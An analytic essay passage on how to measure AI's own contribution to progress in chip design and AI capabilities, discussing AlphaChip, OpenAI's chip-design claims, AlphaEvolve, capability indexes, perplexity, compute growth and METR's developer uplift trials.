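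Chung-Kuan Cheng, Andrew Kahng and colleagues at the University of California San Diego tried to fill that gap in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). They took the code that Google had released, rebuilt the missing parts and ran it on public test circuits. A commercial tool from Cadence, another large supplier, generally gave better results than Google's code. In many cases, so did simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s that makes random changes and accepts fewer bad ones as it runs. Google's code also benefited from starting positions supplied by a commercial tool, and the wires became longer when the researchers removed this information.

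Igor Markov, a specialist in chip placement, criticized the *Nature* paper more broadly in *The False Dawn* (2023). Markov objected that Google had kept its test circuits private and said little about the human designers it used as a baseline. Markov also pointed out that, in Cheng and colleagues' data, Google's method took roughly 30 to 80 hours on three modern designs, while Cadence's tool finished in about two hours or less.

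Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied for Google in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), arguing that Cheng's San Diego team had not run the method as published. They said the team had skipped pre-training, used half as many GPUs and a twentieth as many of the processes that generate practice placements, and stopped before training had converged. The test circuits also used older manufacturing technology than Google's chips. They also noted that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software, though they had their own interest in defending Google's result.

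The complaint that AlphaChip had too little computing is weaker than it looks. It had less than Google would have given it, but still far more than Cadence's tool needed. More computing might well have produced better layouts, but that wouldn't show that AlphaChip does better than Cadence's tool with the same amount of computing.

The complaint about pre-training is stronger. If a method's main advantage is that it learns from earlier circuits, a test that gives it no earlier circuits doesn't measure that advantage. But the compute used for pre-training should then be counted too. If pre-training takes 1,000 GPU-hours and each new block takes another 50, a company with five blocks uses 250 GPU-hours per block, and one with fifty uses 70. Google designs many similar blocks for each TPU, so it is close to the best case for pre-training.

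Google's production figures partly support its side. In 2024 it reported that AlphaChip had placed blocks in three successive generations of TPU, with wires 3.2% shorter than its engineers' versions in the first and 6.2% shorter in the third. Google would be unlikely to keep using a tool that made its chips worse. But the baseline is again Google's own engineers, so the public evidence supports an advantage over them in wire length, not an advantage for AI over the best conventional software at an equal computing budget. Testing a tuned commercial placer on Google's recent TPU blocks would settle much of the argument.

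### OpenAI's circuits for AMD and Jalapeño

The newest large claims are about language models that rewrite RTL. On 18 November 2026 OpenAI published *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models*, which covers its own Jalapeño chip and a collaboration with AMD. Jalapeño is an inference chip, meaning it runs finished AI models instead of training them.

*AI开始优化自己的“大脑”* (2026), from the Chinese news site Ifeng, reports that OpenAI's models improved power, performance and area (PPA) by up to 14% on blocks from AMD's flagship GPU. AMD had already optimised these designs heavily. It included some of the changes in a design it recently sent for manufacture and put others into production files for later versions. OpenAI describes the work as about a year's progress in less than five months. AMD also confirmed single-digit percentage gains on important blocks of its next flagship CPU.

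On Jalapeño, the models shrank a multiplier by about 15% and cut its delay from two clock cycles to one. They also shrank an adder by about 15% without changing its delay. OpenAI estimates that the models' changes together reduced standard-cell area by 13% in the chip's vector unit and 10% in its matrix unit.

These figures have different kinds of baseline:

| Result | Compared with | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
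| Multiplier and adder 15% smaller | The same circuits before the change, both after synthesis | Measured |
| Vector unit 13% smaller, matrix unit 10% smaller | The units without any of the models' changes | Estimated |
| Up to 14% better PPA on AMD's GPU blocks | AMD's existing design | Measured, but the parts of the score are unpublished |
| Single-digit PPA gains on AMD's CPU blocks | AMD's existing design | Measured, and confirmed by AMD |
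| A year's progress in under five months | The pace OpenAI expects without its models | Estimated |

OpenAI confirmed the Jalapeño changes while testing finished chips. Such tests can show that a redesigned circuit works, but nobody built a version without the changes, so the figures for whole units remain estimates.

Even the measured results do not cover the finished product. *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限*, from the technology site Leiphone (雷峰网), explains how some of the saving seen at synthesis can disappear in the layout. If a model merges two adders into one shared adder, synthesis will show fewer gates. But data from distant parts of the chip must then travel to the shared adder, which requires longer wires and extra circuits to select the right input. Savings are also smaller as a share of the whole chip. Synopsys reported in 2023 that the memory maker SK hynix had used DSO.ai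 to save 15% of cell area on one project, but only 5% of the chip's total area.

The 14% is the best result among several designs. OpenAI has not said how much of it came from lower power, higher speed or smaller area, so it can't be read as a GPU that runs 14% faster.

The schedule claim has the least certain baseline. Doing a year's work in under five months means working at least 2.4 times as fast, but the year is a judgement about what engineers would have done, and it depends on how many of them would have worked on these blocks. AMD may have assigned few people to a mature design because further improvement seemed too expensive. If so, a larger team might also have made a year's usual progress in five months.

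A better control would give AMD's engineers the same five months, the same Synopsys tools and the same amount of computing, but no language model. The amount of computing matters because OpenAI's models propose a change, use the tools to check that the circuit still behaves correctly, and score the result. 雷峰网 notes that OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many versions it tried in each round.

Still, these gains are harder to explain by brute search than those of DSO.ai. Synthesis software simplifies the logic it receives, but the RTL fixes where a circuit stores its intermediate results and how it divides work between clock cycles. Changing those choices can produce designs that no combination of tool settings would reach, but it can also introduce errors. For example, a multiplier that finishes a cycle early can break the circuits around it if they are timed to read the answer one cycle later.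 Random edits to RTL would almost always produce a broken circuit, so a model that finds correct, smaller versions is contributing knowledge of circuit design as well as computing time.

OpenAI's own benchmark comes closer to an equal-budget test. Several generations of models tried to improve two small open-source processor cores, PicoRV32 and Ibex, or to design replacements from a written specification. The 9,881 scored runs had various budgets of tokens (pieces of text). With similar budgets of about 112,000 tokens per run, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on the improvement task for both cores, and on PicoRV32 it scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra. That difference can't be due to a longer search, though one model may require more computing per token than another.

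The scores are weaker evidence about commercial chips, because a design could be up to 16 times as large as the original core and still earn points, and the benchmark estimated clock speed after synthesis without checking timing after the wires were in place. All the models scored higher when they designed a core from a specification than when they improved an existing one, but the new designs were allowed to leave out features such as performance counters.

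### How long Jalapeño took

OpenAI also presents the speed of its Jalapeño chip project as evidence that its models accelerated the work. When it announced the chip in June 2026, it put the time from design to production at nine months. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, count about 16 months from the first hiring in mid-2024 to tape-out. Both figures can be right, since a team has to form and make plans before it starts detailed design. If a comparable chip normally takes 24 months, the speedup is 2.7 times using the nine-month figure and 1.5 times using the 16-month figure. For either comparison to be valid, the 24 months would have to be counted from the same starting point as the Jalapeño figure.

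Neither figure separates AI's contribution from other factors. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published the 16-month figure, treats the schedule as proof that AI accelerates chip design, but it also mentions heavy spending, pragmatic design decisions and a very strong team. Broadcom, an experienced chip company, handled the chip's implementation. The models of the time were also weak by current standards. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI began with GPT-4o in early 2025, while 雷峰网 names o3-mini. Such models could suggest a smaller multiplier circuit but could not have run the project.

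A two-by-two test is impossible because OpenAI built the chip only once. The best substitute would be a log of the tasks that determined the tape-out date, with engineers' estimates, recorded beforehand, of how long each would take. Without such a log, the schedule is weak evidence of how much AI contributed, even though 16 months is very fast for a company's first chip.

### When AI writes the port

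So far, the credit for a port's speedup has gone to the hardware and the people who rewrote the software. But AI models can now do the rewriting. The two-by-two test can't measure that contribution, because the new program may contain no AI and would run just as fast if a person had written the same code.

AI's contribution to a port depends on when engineers would have finished it without AI. If a port makes a calculation 45 times as fast, and an AI model finishes the port six months before engineers would have, AI contributes a 45-fold speedup for those six months. After that, the company would have had the speedup anyway. A forecaster measuring in the third month would attribute the whole factor of 45 to AI, but none of it by the ninth, so any claim about AI's contribution has to include the measurement date.

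More generally, let $g$ be the gain per month, $t_{AI}$ the date when AI delivered the program, $t_H$ the date when people would have delivered one equally good, and $t_E$ the date when the program becomes obsolete. AI's credit is

$$g \times \left(\min(t_H,\, t_E) - t_{AI}\right)$$

plus the value of the engineers' time it saved, minus the cost of running the AI. If people would never have written the program, $t_H$ is later than $t_E$ and AI gets the whole gain.

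Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which Alexander Novikov and colleagues describe in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), provides good test cases. Google's Gemini models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the system builds on the best ones. Google used it on kernels, the small programs that carry out an AI model's basic calculations on a chip, and on the design of a chip.

One change improved how a kernel used to train Gemini divides up large matrix multiplications. The kernel became 23% faster on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. By Amdahl's law, the kernel must have taken up about 5% of training time. Google reported that the system took days to do work that would have taken engineers weeks or months.

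If engineers without AI would have found the change three months later, and the kernel stays in use for 18 months, AI's contribution is a 1% saving over three months, or 0.9 days of Google's training computing. If engineers would never have found it, the saving lasts all 18 months and equals 5.4 days. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance to the three-month delay and 30% to "never" should credit AI with 7.5 months of earlier arrival on average, or about 2.3 days of computing. The widely quoted 23% affects this calculation only through the 1%.

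AlphaEvolve also removed unnecessary bits from the RTL of a circuit that multiplies matrices in a future TPU, and Google's chip designers confirmed that the circuit still worked. But Novikov and colleagues add that the synthesis tools later in the process found the same improvement independently, so the finished chip would have been just as small without AlphaEvolve. AI's only contribution was the small convenience of having cleaner RTL earlier.

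AlphaEvolve achieved a speedup of up to 32% in a kernel for FlashAttention, a widely used method for part of a language model's calculations. It did this by editing code that a compiler had already optimised and that engineers rarely modify. No one was going to make these edits by hand, so AI probably deserves credit for most of the gain for as long as the code stays in use.

When AI's program is better than the one people would have written, the formula covers only the part of the gain that people would have reached, and the rest counts as AI's until people match it. Jalapeño offers some evidence, because OpenAI had to write new kernels for it. OpenAI wrote in August 2026 that its latest models were speeding up the programming of the chip. Peddie reports that selected blocks of AI-written software ran 1.5 to 1.8 times as fast as human-written versions, and that the team had additional AI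 models running well within two months. The human versions are unusually helpful because they show what the chip could do without AI's code. But the blocks were selected, and if the engineers spent only a few days on their versions, a few more weeks of work might have reduced the ratio.

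## Taking compute growth out of AI capability trends

AI companies release leading models every few months, so there are many more data points on the pace of AI progress than on that of chip design. To estimate how much of the AI progress came from better software, an analyst needs a measure that works for both weak and strong models, and then has to subtract the effect of larger training runs. Choices at either step can change the answer several-fold.

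### How a capability index works

A single benchmark is useful only for a while, because early models score close to zero on it and later ones close to 100%. A capability index joins many benchmarks into one longer scale. The best known, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), combined 37 benchmarks in the spring of 2026, according to Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Epoch AI has also built a mathematics index, scaled to be comparable with the ECI, and its formula shows how the method works. The probability that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly is

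$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the question's difficulty and $a_j$ is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. A program finds the values that best fit all the results at once. If $a_j$ is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty is right half the time. A model two units better is right 88% of the time, and one four units better 98% of the time. The raw score barely moves between the last two, but the index counts that step as equal to the one before it.

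On the ECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so these scores don't show that GPT-5 is 15% more capable. Forecasters instead use the slope of the best score to date. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a slope of 8.3 points a year until April 2024 and 15.5 points a year from then until December 2025. Comparing the two slopes assumes that a point represents as much progress at the top of the scale as at the bottom. If a point represented less progress at the top, steady progress would look like an acceleration.

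The slope also depends on which tests go into the index. The three metrics on which Epoch AI found an acceleration consist mostly of programming and mathematics, which are natural targets for reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers. The metric with no acceleration came from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives models five attempts to submit working code without outside tools. Developers have not concentrated on this setting. WeirdML also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real acceleration might not have shown up.

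Anthropic calculates its own version of the index (AECI), partly from internal benchmarks. Todd's best guess is that it gives more weight to coding and long autonomous tasks. On the AECI, Claude Mythos Preview appeared to make six months of progress in two months. When an outside analyst converted its score to the ECI scale, the model was roughly on the industry's trend. Both results came from Anthropic's data, so they differ because of the conversion and the choice of whose earlier models define the trend.

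Developers can also tune their models to the tests, which raises scores more than usefulness. A 2026 Epoch AI review of software progress treats this as a reason for only slightly more scepticism about fast progress, because models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks.

### Converting index points into compute

To subtract the effect of compute growth, an analyst has to know how many points a larger training run would have added to a model's score with the same software. Epoch AI's scores for Meta's Llama 3.1 models allow a rough estimate. Meta trained all three sizes on the same text, so training compute was roughly proportional to model size. The largest model used about 51 times as much compute as the smallest and scored 127.7, compared with 115.5 for the smallest. That is a gain of about 7.2 points for each tenfold increase in compute.

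An Epoch AI estimate from 2024, which Whitfill and colleagues cite, put the growth of training compute for leading models at 4 to 5 times a year. At 4.5 times, compute alone would add 4.7 points a year. Before April 2024, that leaves 3.6 of the 8.3 points for software, and

$$10^{3.6/7.2} \approx 3.2$$

so software progress would have been worth a 3.2-fold increase in compute each year.

The result is very sensitive to the conversion rate. Between the small and medium Llama models, the rate was about 10 points for each tenfold increase in compute, which would imply software progress of only 1.5 times a year. Between the medium and large models it was 3.5 points, which would imply more than 50 times a year. Whitfill and colleagues saw the same flattening in time horizons, and suggest that it occurred because Meta trained the larger models on no more text, so those models used their compute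 less efficiently. Adjusting for this straightened the line, but it is still based on a handful of models.

The calculation also leaves out the compute that models use when they answer. Epoch AI's score for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, comes from a setting that allows 64,000 tokens of reasoning. If developers let newer models reason for longer, the extra compute raises the index, and the calculation counts that gain in the software residual. A cleaner comparison would give old and new models the same compute budget per question.

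### Perplexity as an alternative

Researchers can avoid choosing benchmarks by using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A model that gives each correct next token a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity means better prediction. The logarithm of perplexity is the loss that developers track during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training on text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), by OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a shared measure for comparing developers and published OpenAI's own figures.

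*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fits two lines to the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's code. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, or seven times as fast.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, published the company's loss curve in reply, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but sees three drawbacks in using it to limit AI development. As oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) summarises them, loss misses what models gain from reinforcement learning, developers can shift the number by changing how they train or test, and a limit on loss would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which could be riskier.

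The objection about reinforcement learning matters most for attribution. GPT-4o and o3 had almost the same loss (about 0.904 and 0.902) but scored 127 and 149 on Anthropic's index. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137. Ivanov estimated this gap in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, using 19 open-weight reasoning models. Among models with equal perplexity, the ECI score still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the pace of the best of these models (95% interval 35% to 75%). A loss curve therefore misses roughly half of the progress in these models, though the share may differ for the leading companies' models.

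Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) show in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a perplexity limit would be easy to manipulate. A developer could build a very capable model that never writes the letter Z, and its perplexity on ordinary text would be very high. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic is also concerned that companies held back by a limit could spend the time finding better training methods.

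The two kinds of measure also disagree about 2026, when OpenAI's perplexity broke from its trend but the ECI did not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR tentatively attributes the gap to differences in how much models gain from writing more tokens before they answer, which perplexity doesn't capture. Until someone tests this, a forecast question about "AI progress in 2026" could resolve either way depending on the measure.

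### More spending and better chips

Compute can grow because companies spend more or because each dollar buys more. Korinek and McKelvey (2026), in *Measuring the AI Economy*, separate the two for the United States. They start from the electricity that AI data centres use, work out how many hours each type of chip ran, and value those hours at rental prices. Spending grew by 145% in 2024 and 142% in 2025, while computing capacity grew by 212% and 214%. Dividing one growth factor by the other gives the gain from cheaper computing:

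$$\frac{3.12}{2.45} \approx 1.27 \qquad\qquad \frac{3.14}{2.42} \approx 1.30$$

The abstract rounds these growth rates down to "over 140%" and "over 200%", which would give 1.25. On a log scale, spending accounts for nearly four fifths of the growth in capacity and better chips for the rest.

Korinek and McKelvey hold the rental price of each type of chip constant, so the factor of 1.27 comes entirely from the switch to newer types. According to Todd, the price of computing usually falls by about 30% a year, which would mean a factor of 1.43, but it rose by about 30% over four months in early 2026. When prices rise, a laboratory can spend more without running more experiments. Counting arithmetic operations creates an error in the other direction, because it leaves out improvements in memory and in the connections between chips.

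As a check, Korinek and McKelvey repeated the estimate with Epoch AI's data on worldwide chip sales and found that spending grew by 291% in 2024 and 166% in 2025. The 2025 figure is fairly close to the American one, but the 2024 figure is much higher. They attribute the gap to geography and regard the two methods as consistent. For 2024, an analyst should probably do the calculation with both figures.

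The paper estimates that quality-adjusted AI output grew by more than 2,000% a year. In 2024 it grew by 2,290%, to about 24 times the previous year's level. The estimate assumes that half of AI computing goes to research and training and half to running models for users. For the research half, physical computing grew by a factor of 3.1. The paper multiplies this by an outside estimate that software progress roughly triples what a unit of computing achieves each year, which gives about 8.8. For the other half, the price of a token from a model of fixed ability fell by 97% a year. Answers also became 2.2 times as long, so the effective price fell by 94%, and spending bought about 39 times as much. Averaging 8.8 and 39 gives the overall factor of 24.

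| Source of growth in 2024 | Factor | Logarithmic share |
|---|---|---|
| More spending | 2.45 | 28% |
| Newer chips | 1.27 | 8% |
| Quality adjustment | 7.7 | 64% |

Korinek and McKelvey's figure of "over 2,000%" is a lower bound only in the sense that they rounded it down. The quality adjustment could be too high or too low, because nobody knows how closely benchmark scores track economic value. The figure is also not evidence of how fast software is progressing, because they calculated it using an assumption about software progress.

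### Why estimates of software progress differ so much

The outside estimate, made by Anson Ho and colleagues in 2024, was that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in pretraining fell about threefold each year. Updated data later widened the 95% interval to between 1.5 and 64 times. Epoch AI's 2026 review collects newer central estimates, from 3 to about 20 times a year. Its author's best guess is 10 times, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

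One common method is to choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it, and measure how quickly the training compute they needed fell. There are usually only a few such models, so an unusual pair can produce an absurd result. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that were a monthly trend, the compute needed would fall by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million, each year. The difference probably arose because OpenAI had better software than xAI (the developer of Grok) all along.

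Statistical models can contain a subtler version of the same error. In one of its own estimates, Epoch AI assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given date. Parker Whitfill pointed out that dropping this assumption could make the estimated growth rate much higher or much lower, down to as little as one-ninth of the original estimate.

There are other gaps in the data:

- Companies rarely publish training compute, and outsiders know even less about the compute used after pretraining. Most estimates therefore miss much of the progress behind reasoning models.
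- A developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, a technique known as distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance for 3% of the compute. Analysts usually count only the small model's training, so the teacher's compute shows up as software progress.

Whitfill and colleagues avoid one of these problems by measuring time horizons, which include the gains from later stages of training. Time horizons doubled about every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. Given the slope of 0.45 between compute and time horizon described earlier, this implies that effective compute grew about 14-fold a year. Training compute grew roughly fourfold, so software contributed the remaining factor of about 3.5. That agrees with Ho and colleagues' estimate, but the 95% interval runs from about 2 to 37.

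A simpler comparison suggests the progress is at least real. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 and does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Epoch AI converts the difference into a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. I put the most weight on that range for pretraining, but would not rule out 10 times a year once reasoning training is included.

### Innovations that pay off only at scale

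The usual calculation of software progress assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute in small and large training runs. Some algorithms save more as runs get larger, so even a perfect estimate of software progress would include some of the effect of compute growth.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which Epoch AI's review discusses, provides the clearest evidence. Its experiments compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. In a training run of $10^{15}$ operations, the transformer needed 6.3 times less compute to reach the same result. At $3 \times 10^{16}$ operations, it needed 26 times less, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplied the advantage by about 2.6. Extrapolating the trends to $10^{23}$ operations gives a total efficiency gain of more than 20,000-fold. Most of that comes from two changes,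 the switch to transformers and a better balance between a model's size and its training data.

Suppose a laboratory already uses transformers, discovers nothing for a year and trains with 4.5 times as much compute. By the same arithmetic, its advantage over the LSTM grows by a factor of about 1.9. An analyst who uses the LSTM as the baseline would record that growth as software progress, although only the size of the training run changed. If an AI system helped the researchers that year, the analyst could easily credit it with the gain.

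The weak point is the extrapolation to $10^{23}$ operations. The largest LSTM experiments used less than $10^{17}$, so the figure is a guess about runs more than a million times as large. The paper also took its figure for improvements in data from other studies.

Data could explain much of the rest. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with every combination of public recipes and text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. At $10^{19}$ operations, better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. If the two effects multiply, the total reduction is 44-fold over six years, or 1.9-fold a year. These runs were also small and left out everything after pretraining.

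In its review, Epoch AI sees a role for both better data and innovations that need scale, but notes that capabilities kept improving over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data more easily explains that improvement. It also allows for a larger contribution from AI, since AI models now write and filter a lot of training data.

### Compute as the cause of software progress

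Compute may drive software progress in another way, because researchers need it to test their ideas. Whitfill and colleagues build a forecast on this. In the notation used earlier, their model settles into a state where

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_E$$

so software efficiency grows in proportion to the growth of experiment compute. If training compute and experiment compute grow together, both parts of effective compute depend on them. Halving the growth of compute would then halve the growth of time horizons, even though the first round of growth accounting credits about half of the progress to software. When they add human researchers to the model, halving compute growth still cuts the growth of time horizons by about 45%.

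OpenAI projected in 2025 that its compute would grow more slowly after about 2028. In the model, this slowdown means that AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.

But in the model's main version, only experiment compute limits software progress. This means AI researchers can't speed anything up, so its forecasts aren't evidence that AI contributes little. The data can't show how much AI contributes either, because compute, staff and time horizons all grew steadily from 2019 to 2025. A period in which capability accelerated but compute did not would be much more informative.

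### The acceleration of 2024

The change in the ECI's slope in 2024 looks like such a period. The later slope is 1.85 times the earlier one, with a 90% interval from 1.3 to 3.1. METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration, of 40%, in October 2024. On the conversion used above, compute growth alone could explain the ECI's acceleration only if training compute had started growing more than 40-fold a year, which is not plausible.

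AI research assistants could not plausibly have nearly doubled the pace of the whole industry either. In April 2024, the best public models could suggest a few lines of code, but their time horizons on METR's tests were less than ten minutes.

Epoch AI links the change to reasoning models, but the first of these, OpenAI's o1-preview, came out in September 2024, after both the estimated break in April and the end of its 90% interval in August. The fitting method could explain this, because it forced the two trend lines to meet. If reasoning models brought a sudden jump, the later line would have to start rising before the jump to meet the earlier one. Epoch AI's April 2026 analysis, which found the jump and steeper trend described at the start, did not require the lines to meet. However, several smooth curves, which have no break point, fitted almost as well.

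The same explanation may cover a later acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, points out that the 2024 change happened at OpenAI. Anthropic's models began improving faster only in late 2025, also by a factor of about two. Many people attribute that second acceleration, which METR has since examined with Anthropic's data, to coding agents, but nostalgebraist suggests it could be the benefit of large-scale reasoning training, reaching Anthropic a year later.

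I think this is a serious objection to crediting AI. OpenAI also had capable coding agents by late 2025, so if agents were the cause, its models' progress should have sped up again around the same time. That speedup might still have come later, once OpenAI's researchers had learned to use the agents well.

### Large training runs that look like acceleration

A company can also move ahead of its trend by training an unusually large model. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, is probably an example. Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimates its score from Anthropic's chart at about 161, compared with about 153 for Claude Opus 4.6 two months earlier. Anthropic's estimate of the acceleration depended mostly on a single model. Starting the new trend at Opus 4.5 made the slope 1.86 times as steep, and starting it one model later made it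 4.28 times as steep.

Todd notes that Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. If training compute was also five times what the trend would predict, the conversion rate of 7.2 points would add about 5 points. Two months of ordinary progress would add another 2.6. Together these would nearly account for the 8-point jump, although the conversion rate comes from a different index and much weaker models. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research and said AI models had given no significant help.

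Later progress is the best test, because after a one-off increase in model size, progress should return to its old slope from a higher starting point, whereas faster research should keep the slope steep. Claude Opus 4.7 came out nine days after the Mythos announcement and was only about 1 point above the old trend, according to Anthropic's documentation, as quoted in a comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*. That fits a one-off jump, but Opus models are smaller than Mythos, and nine days is too short for Mythos to have helped much. With several more months of data, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart of Anthropic's models in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump to a larger family of models, followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before, fitted quite well.

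OpenAI's sudden improvement in perplexity may have a similar cause. *gw's Shortform* (2026) argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem around March 2026. On this account, OpenAI applied two years of accumulated research at once and trained several larger models on compute it already had.

The published slopes allow a rough check of whether postponed progress explains the faster improvement. Nine months at the new rate lowers log-perplexity by about 0.117. Two years of postponed progress plus nine ordinary months, all at the old rate, would lower it by about 0.06, or half as much. The old rate may understate normal progress because it includes the years when pretraining was stuck, and larger training runs could account for the rest of the difference. If OpenAI published the training compute for each of its models, outsiders could subtract the effect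 of compute and see whether any improvement remained to attribute to AI researchers.

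## Trials and surveys of how much AI speeds up researchers

In trend data, AI's contribution is part of the speedup that measured factors don't explain, along with the effects of anything the analyst didn't measure. A randomised trial can measure AI's contribution directly, though only on a small scale. Experimenters randomly assign which people work with AI, or which tasks they may use it for, and compare the results. Surveys are cheaper and can cover a whole company, but they depend on people's guesses about how long their work would have taken without AI.

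### What a trial has to hold fixed

As with the two-by-two test in chip design, a difference between the groups can be attributed to AI only if both have the same hardware, computing budget, task and standard of quality. Computing budgets are easy to overlook, but AI agents can launch many experiments at once, so unless the experimenters cap experiment compute for both groups, they measure the combined effect of AI and extra compute.

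Trials also have to randomize AI use after people have chosen their tasks. Otherwise people will use AI where they expect it to help most, and the comparison will partly reflect which tasks were easy.

Experimenters can randomise tasks or people. If they randomise tasks, each participant does some with AI and some without, so differences in skill between participants largely cancel out. If they randomise people, each participant works either with AI or without it throughout. This suits a task nobody can do twice, but a few unusually fast people in one group can distort the result, so the trial needs more participants.

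### METR's developer trials

METR ran the best-known trial of this kind between February and June 2025, and METR (2026) compares its result with a later one. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster.

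The slowdown result is now out of date, since it comes from the generation of models that included Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Kwa (2026) attributes the developers' misjudgement partly to inexperience with AI tools. Even in 2025 the result was less general than many readers assumed. The reanalysis *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* assumes that the true effect varies between groups of people as much as it does in medical and economic trials. On that assumption, other researchers repeating the trial could find anything from 55% less time with AI to 193% more (a 95% interval). The probability that AI slowed developers on average was between 66% and 79%.

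METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It covered more than 800 tasks from 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first trial. In the table below, the speed factor is one divided by the relative time, so a task that takes 18% less time has a factor of 1/0.82, or 1.22.

| Trial and participants | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Speed factor |
|---|---|---|---|
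| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84 |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22 |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04 |

Both of the later intervals include zero, but the bigger problem is that some developers and tasks are missing from the data. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so some of the most enthusiastic users declined to take part. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged participation too. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer avoided submitting anything that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

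Suppose a developer has tasks that would take 100 hours without AI. AI would save 5% of the time on tasks that make up 60 of those hours and 50% on the tasks that make up the other 40, so all the work would take 57 + 20 = 77 hours, a saving of 23%. If the developer submits only tasks from the 60-hour group, the trial finds a saving of 5% instead of 23%.

In addition, one developer completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Some worked on something else while an agent ran, which made it hard to measure how long a task took. Others did different work with AI, such as writing more tests and documentation, so the two groups of tasks didn't meet the same standard. METR thinks its estimates are probably a lower bound on AI's effect and very weak evidence of the effect's size. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that the method itself has become unreliable, but also describes the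 new data as a sign that recent models do speed developers up materially.

Even with perfect compliance, a trial could overstate how much AI has contributed to progress. *Cyborg evals* argues that engineers who are used to AI have become slower without it, and gives the hypothetical example of a task that took people 8 hours in 2024 and now takes them 20. If the same task takes 5 hours with AI, a trial today would find a speedup of 4, while a comparison with the engineers of 2024 would give 1.6. The first figure is right for a company that wants to know how much losing its AI tools tomorrow would slow it down. The second is closer for a forecaster comparing today's progress with progress in a world that never had the tools.

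### One task, two models

In its February 2026 update, METR listed several ways to fix the method, including giving everyone the same task and randomising people instead of tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), published in November, describes a pilot that did both. Participants each had eight hours of active human time to make a fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing model further training) run faster. Each was randomly assigned to work with either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

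METR then measured how long people with Fable 5 took to match the performance that people with Opus 4.6 had reached at the end of their eight hours. They took about 4.4 hours of active work, which gives a speedup of 1.8 (8/4.4).

This design avoids the worst problems of the earlier trial. Nobody has to work without AI, so enthusiasts have no reason to stay away, and participants don't have to remember how to program by hand. There is only one task, so participants can't hold back the tasks that suit AI best.

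The pilot compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, so it doesn't show how much faster either makes people than working without AI. If Opus 4.6 makes people 1.2 times as fast at this task as they would be without AI, then Fable 5 makes them about 1.2 × 1.8 = 2.2 times as fast. If Opus 4.6 already doubles their speed, Fable 5 makes them 3.6 times as fast. The pilot's result is consistent with both cases. Of the comparisons available to the managers of the imaginary laboratory in the first section, the pilot makes the one with earlier AI tools but not the one with no AI tools.

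A series of such trials could eventually connect the two. Experimenters would compare each new model with the one before it, then multiply the measured speedups together, much as statisticians chain price indexes from year to year. The chain would still have to start with a trustworthy comparison against work done without AI, and errors would compound at each step. The first METR trial might provide that starting point for early 2025, but its tasks were very different from speeding up a script.

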